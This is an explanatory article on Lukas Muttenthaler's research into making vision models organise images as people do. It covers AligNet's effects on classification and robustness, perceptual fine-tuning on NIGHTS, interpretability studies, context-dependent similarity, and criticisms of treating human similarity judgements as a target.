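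Agreement with the majority is a limited goal. Muttenthaler and his co-authors acknowledge that judgements differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws that a technical system may do better not to copy. Their models also ignore context, a limitation that Muttenthaler and others examined in a 2026 study.

### Effects on other vision tasks

To test whether the changes helped with tasks other than similarity judgements, the researchers froze the models and trained simple classifiers on their representations. With one labelled image per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain they mention is for DINOv2, whose accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

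They also tested the models under distribution shift with the BREEDS benchmarks. A classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Every model improved on all four BREEDS datasets. All the main models also improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. ViT-B still got only 15.2% of these photographs right after fine-tuning.

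The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences said in its press release that the models showed "no loss in performance" and had relative gains of 25% to 150% on practical tasks. The first claim is too strong. One-shot accuracy did not improve in eight of the 40 cases. According to the supplement, the SigLIP models also got slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions such as sketches, and DINOv1 at judging which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original.

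The benefits also seem to shrink as the original model gets stronger. In additional tests, CLIP generally gained more than SigLIP, and the newer SigLIP2 gained less than either. On the ImageNet robustness tests, the effect on SigLIP2 was negligible or harmful. Among the ImageNet classifiers, though, larger models gained more. With ten labelled images per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

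AligNet does not replace ordinary training. A ViT-B trained only on AligNet's triplets did about as well as the other fine-tuned models on the two BREEDS datasets with the broadest categories. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

The researchers varied the method to see which parts mattered. Choosing triplets completely at random made one-shot accuracy consistently worse, while using ImageNet's own categories instead of the clusters made almost no difference. Most of the benefit remained with a hundredth of the images or triplets.

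The most important of these tests removed the human judgements. The researchers generated the same kind of dataset using the original SigLIP model as teacher, without the adapter trained on THINGS, and fine-tuned the students on it. ViT-B's accuracy on coarse Levels triplets rose from 36.10% to 56.15%, compared with 67.72% with AligNet, while DINOv2's fell from 57.38% to 49.37%. Much of the gain in agreement with people therefore depends on the human judgements.

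Human judgements matter much less for one-shot classification. AligNet did better than the version without human data in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was statistically significant but small, and most of the one-shot improvement came from learning from a strong teacher.

Human data may matter more under distribution shift. Even the teacher improved on BREEDS when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own AligNet labels, and some students outperformed it on one of the datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that the human part of the data was responsible. The evidence is indirect, though, because they compared practical performance with and without human judgements only on one-shot classification.

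## What he means by alignment, and where its benefits stop

In AI research, "alignment" often means making a system pursue the goals or values that people intend. Muttenthaler mostly uses the word more narrowly, to mean whether a system organises things as people do. He and Ilia Sucholutsky set out this meaning in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, on which they are equal first authors. The paper first appeared in 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025.

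### A framework for comparing systems

Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and their co-authors argue that the fields that study representational alignment keep rediscovering each other's ideas under different names. Their framework describes each study by five things that researchers can control:

- the data, such as a set of images
- the two systems, such as a person and a neural network
- the measurements of each system, such as a person's choices or the activity in one layer of a network
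- the embeddings, which are the representations that researchers infer from those measurements
- the alignment function, which turns the two sets of embeddings into a single score

The framework leaves the choice of alignment function open, although that choice can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the opposite. The two would score as identical under a regression that predicts one system's activity from the other's, because both contain the same information. But comparing the distances between stimuli would make them look very different, because a different signal dominates the distances in each system. The paper therefore recommends using several measures where possible.

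Studies in this field have one of three aims. Measuring alignment means scoring how similar two systems are without changing either, as Muttenthaler did with nearly 80 existing networks. Bridging means mapping two systems into a shared space, for example to pool brain scans from different people. Increasing alignment means changing at least one system to make it more like the other, which is the aim of both the gLocal transform and AligNet.

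A flexible enough network can probably be trained to match almost any set of human answers, so a good fit on the training data is weak evidence of alignment. The framework paper therefore requires tests on new data and either a small training set or a limit on how much the model's parameters may change. AligNet sets such a limit by penalizing changes to the student's parameters.

### Similar representations and shared values

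Value alignment is the attempt to build systems that act according to human values. A system can have human-like representations without being aligned in this sense. For example, a camera system's model might group elephants with rhinos, keep both apart from cattle and trucks, and pick the same odd one out as people on every triplet of images. A ranger could use the system to count the animals, or a poacher could use it to find them. Its representational alignment score would be the same either way, because the score depends only on how the model organises images. Conversely, a factory scanner might group parts as no person would and still do exactly what its owner wants.

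*Getting aligned on representational alignment* states that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour. For example, two sorting algorithms can produce the same ordered list by different steps.

The paper does suggest a possible link with value alignment. Researchers usually judge a model's values by its behaviour, but good behaviour in a test does not show that the model will behave well elsewhere. Examining the model's representations might help. The paper cites Zou and colleagues, who looked for dimensions in a model's representations that relate to honesty and manipulated them to encourage honest behaviour. The paper suggests that human-like representations could at least prepare a model for such targeted methods. Muttenthaler's experiments on similarity judgements don't test this.

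The *Nature* paper, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, is similarly cautious. It proposes that teaching models how concepts relate at several levels of abstraction "may contribute" to solving the general problem of human-aligned AI. Its discussion also mentions concerns about trustworthiness and safety, and presents AligNet as a way to reduce some failures of vision models. The experiments cover similarity judgements and image classification, so they support a claim about reliability much better than one about values.

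### His public statements

Muttenthaler's public statements are also about reliability. In BIFOLD's 2026 profile, he says he wants to develop vision foundation models that can handle unfamiliar data, much as the human brain adapts to unfamiliar situations. He names autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as applications "where both reliability and transparency are key". The profile's writer adds that the field wants AI systems to "think more like we do" and reports, without quoting Muttenthaler, that he considers representational alignment a foundational problem for the next generation of AI.

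In a 2025 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, Muttenthaler says the AligNet study's central question is what machine learning systems lack to behave like humans, both in performance and in how they form and organise representations. The quotes in the release claiming that AligNet makes AI more interpretable come from Müller and Lampinen. Muttenthaler does not discuss catastrophic risk or AI regulation in either text.

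### Which tasks benefit

Whether human judgements make a model more reliable depends on the judgements and on the task. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models on a different kind of judgement from those in THINGS. The dataset, NIGHTS, contains about 20,000 triplets of synthetic images, each made up of a reference image and two variations. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. All three images show roughly the same content but differ in details such as pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets for which six to ten people all made the same choice.

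The researchers fine-tuned several vision models, including DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP, to minimise

max(0, 0.05 + d_chosen − d_rejected)

Here d_chosen is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the reference and the variation people chose, and d_rejected is the distance between the reference and the other variation. The loss is zero when the chosen variation is closer to the reference than the other by at least 0.05. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

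They then tested the models on tasks that have little to do with judging similarity. The table shows how many of the reported scores improved for the two models included in all four tests.

| Task | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Estimating depth from one image | 17 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Finding the same garment in other photographs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

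Across six models, every garment-search score improved, as did 35 of 36 counting scores. DINOv2's average counting error on one dataset fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84. In the garment search, a combination of three models ranked the right item first 23.39% of the time, up from 13.54%.

On segmentation and depth, the newer DINOv2 gained less from alignment than DINO, much as AligNet's benefits seemed to shrink for stronger models. But DINOv2's developers had used some of the test datasets to prepare its training data, which may also explain the difference.

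The fine-tuned models got worse at classifying natural images. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS makes models treat images that look alike as similar, which is unhelpful when animals of different species look alike. Performance on specialised images, including medical ones, mostly stayed the same. The fine-tuned models did help in one medical test, by choosing more useful labelled examples for OpenFlamingo, a separate model that classified the images. This is limited support for the medical uses Muttenthaler has in mind.

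The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with the same number of triplets from other datasets. Fine-tuning on THINGS triplets made counting and garment search worse. Triplets built from ImageNet categories had little effect, as did judgements about blurred or otherwise distorted image patches.

AligNet never fine-tunes its students directly on THINGS, so the comparison does not show that AligNet would harm counting. But its human information does come from THINGS, and its main practical tests were all on classification. Judgements about broad concepts seem to suit classification, while judgements about visual appearance seem to suit counting and search. The label "human-aligned" is therefore too vague to predict what a model will be good at.

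### Whether aligned models are easier to understand

Muttenthaler also wants models used in medicine and driving to be transparent. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* offers direct evidence by comparing DINOv2 with a version aligned to human similarity judgements and with the newer DINOv3. The aligned model's features (the visual patterns to which parts of a network respond) were significantly easier to interpret than those of the other two models. They tended to cover smaller areas of an image but were also less visually rich, so the model may have become easier to understand partly by representing less.

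Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied six models, none of them trained with AligNet. They showed people examples of what activated a feature, then asked them to describe the feature in words or click where it would respond in a new image. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking test, where chance is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, a standard ImageNet classifier scored 86, ahead of CLIP (79.7), DINOv3 (79.6), SigLIP (71.4) and DINOv2 (71).

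Models that matched people's broad categories had more interpretable features, but those that matched people's finer perceptual judgements did not. This is encouraging for AligNet, which changes broad categories most, but a correlation across six models is weak evidence. The finding also fits poorly with the Levels results, where the ImageNet classifier ViT-B agreed with people on coarse triplets much less than DINOv2 did. The two groups may have measured broad agreement differently.

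People were also most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though they did worst on that model's clicking test. In a hospital, such false confidence could be worse than knowing that a model is hard to understand. Testing what people can predict, as Colin and colleagues did, is therefore a better check on transparency than asking whether a model's features look sensible.

### Similarity depends on context

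All the models above give an image one fixed representation, whatever surrounds it, whereas people adjust to context. In the example of the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart, a photograph of a deer draws people's attention to the animals. Born and colleagues built a model that can adjust in this way.

The researchers used an existing dataset in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six unchosen ones. They treated the central image as the context and the unchosen image as the odd one out.

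The model first transforms and rescales each image's representation x, and then computes the similarity of images i and j in context c:

x̃ = (Wx + b) / ‖Wx + b‖

s(i, j | c) = x̃_iᵀ A_c x̃_j

A small single-layer network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the second formula gives ordinary cosine similarity. Any other A_c gives some directions in the representation space more weight than others. The model builds A_c as B_cᵀB_c, where B_c has far fewer rows than columns, so each context can emphasise only a limited number of directions. The softmax then turns the three similarities into probabilities, as in the earlier work. During training, penalties keep both W and A_c close to the identity matrix.

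As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose each representation has two values, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart, which includes a horse, is (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the cart's similarity becomes 1.2 to the dog and 0.4 to the canoe, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

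The researchers tested the method on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier, each in its original form and after AligNet. Adding context raised odd-one-out accuracy for all six models, by up to 15% over the same transformation without context. With both AligNet and context, DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT classifier performed about equally well.

This result shows a limit of AligNet. Without the context step, an AligNet model always gives the same answer to the same triplet. If people choose the dog in one context and the canoe in another, the model must be wrong in at least one of them, and more training on fixed similarities cannot fix this. AligNet is still a useful starting point, since the method works on top of it.

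But the dataset probably gives context a larger role than it has in an ordinary odd-one-out task. People chose the images most similar to the central one, so that image largely determined which of the three counted as the odd one out. The gain is also in agreement with people, and does not show that context would improve other vision tasks.

The model also leaves out some influences on human judgement, including a person's goals and what they saw just before. It always gives the same similarity for i and j as for j and i, whereas people's comparisons can depend on which item serves as the reference. Born and colleagues also mention the opposite approach, removing the effects of context from human judgements before training on them.

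### Objections to human similarity as a target

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) is evidence against assuming that human-likeness and good generalisation always go together. It compares models with human ratings of distorted photographs. Larger models matched the human ratings less closely, as did models trained with more data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or stronger regularisation (limits that discourage overfitting). Developers use both techniques to help models cope with new data. The study concerns low-level perception, whereas AligNet targets concepts, so it does not contradict the AligNet results.

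The framework paper cites a finding by Sucholutsky and Griffiths that models whose representations were either very similar to people's or very different from them learned new tasks from few examples better than models in between. A modest increase in alignment could therefore make a model worse at this kind of learning.

Evidence from outside AligNet's original tests also supports it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine AligNet models with their originals. Average accuracy in predicting people's triplet choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The models also became better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, with the average correlation rising from 0.352 to 0.404. This gain is small, but it makes it less likely that AligNet only teaches models to do well on odd-one-out questions.

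Another objection is that there may be no single human view to copy. *Aligned Machine* (2026), which introduces a test of how models compare texts and images, treats disagreement between people as useful information. NIGHTS, by contrast, leaves out triplets on which people disagree. AligNet is in between because its soft labels record that a choice is close, but not whether different groups of people would choose differently.

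*Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes a study of 1,010 word meanings in 41 languages. Number and kinship words matched well across languages, but words for natural kinds, such as animals and plants, matched much less closely. These differences could matter for the everyday objects and animals in THINGS. The paper also warns that developers who align a model with people choose which people to align it with, sometimes without realising it, and that this choice can build in biases.

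Muttenthaler and his co-authors accept part of this criticism. In the *Nature* paper, they propose further work on learning from human knowledge without copying human imperfections, but they do not explain how developers would distinguish the knowledge from the imperfections.
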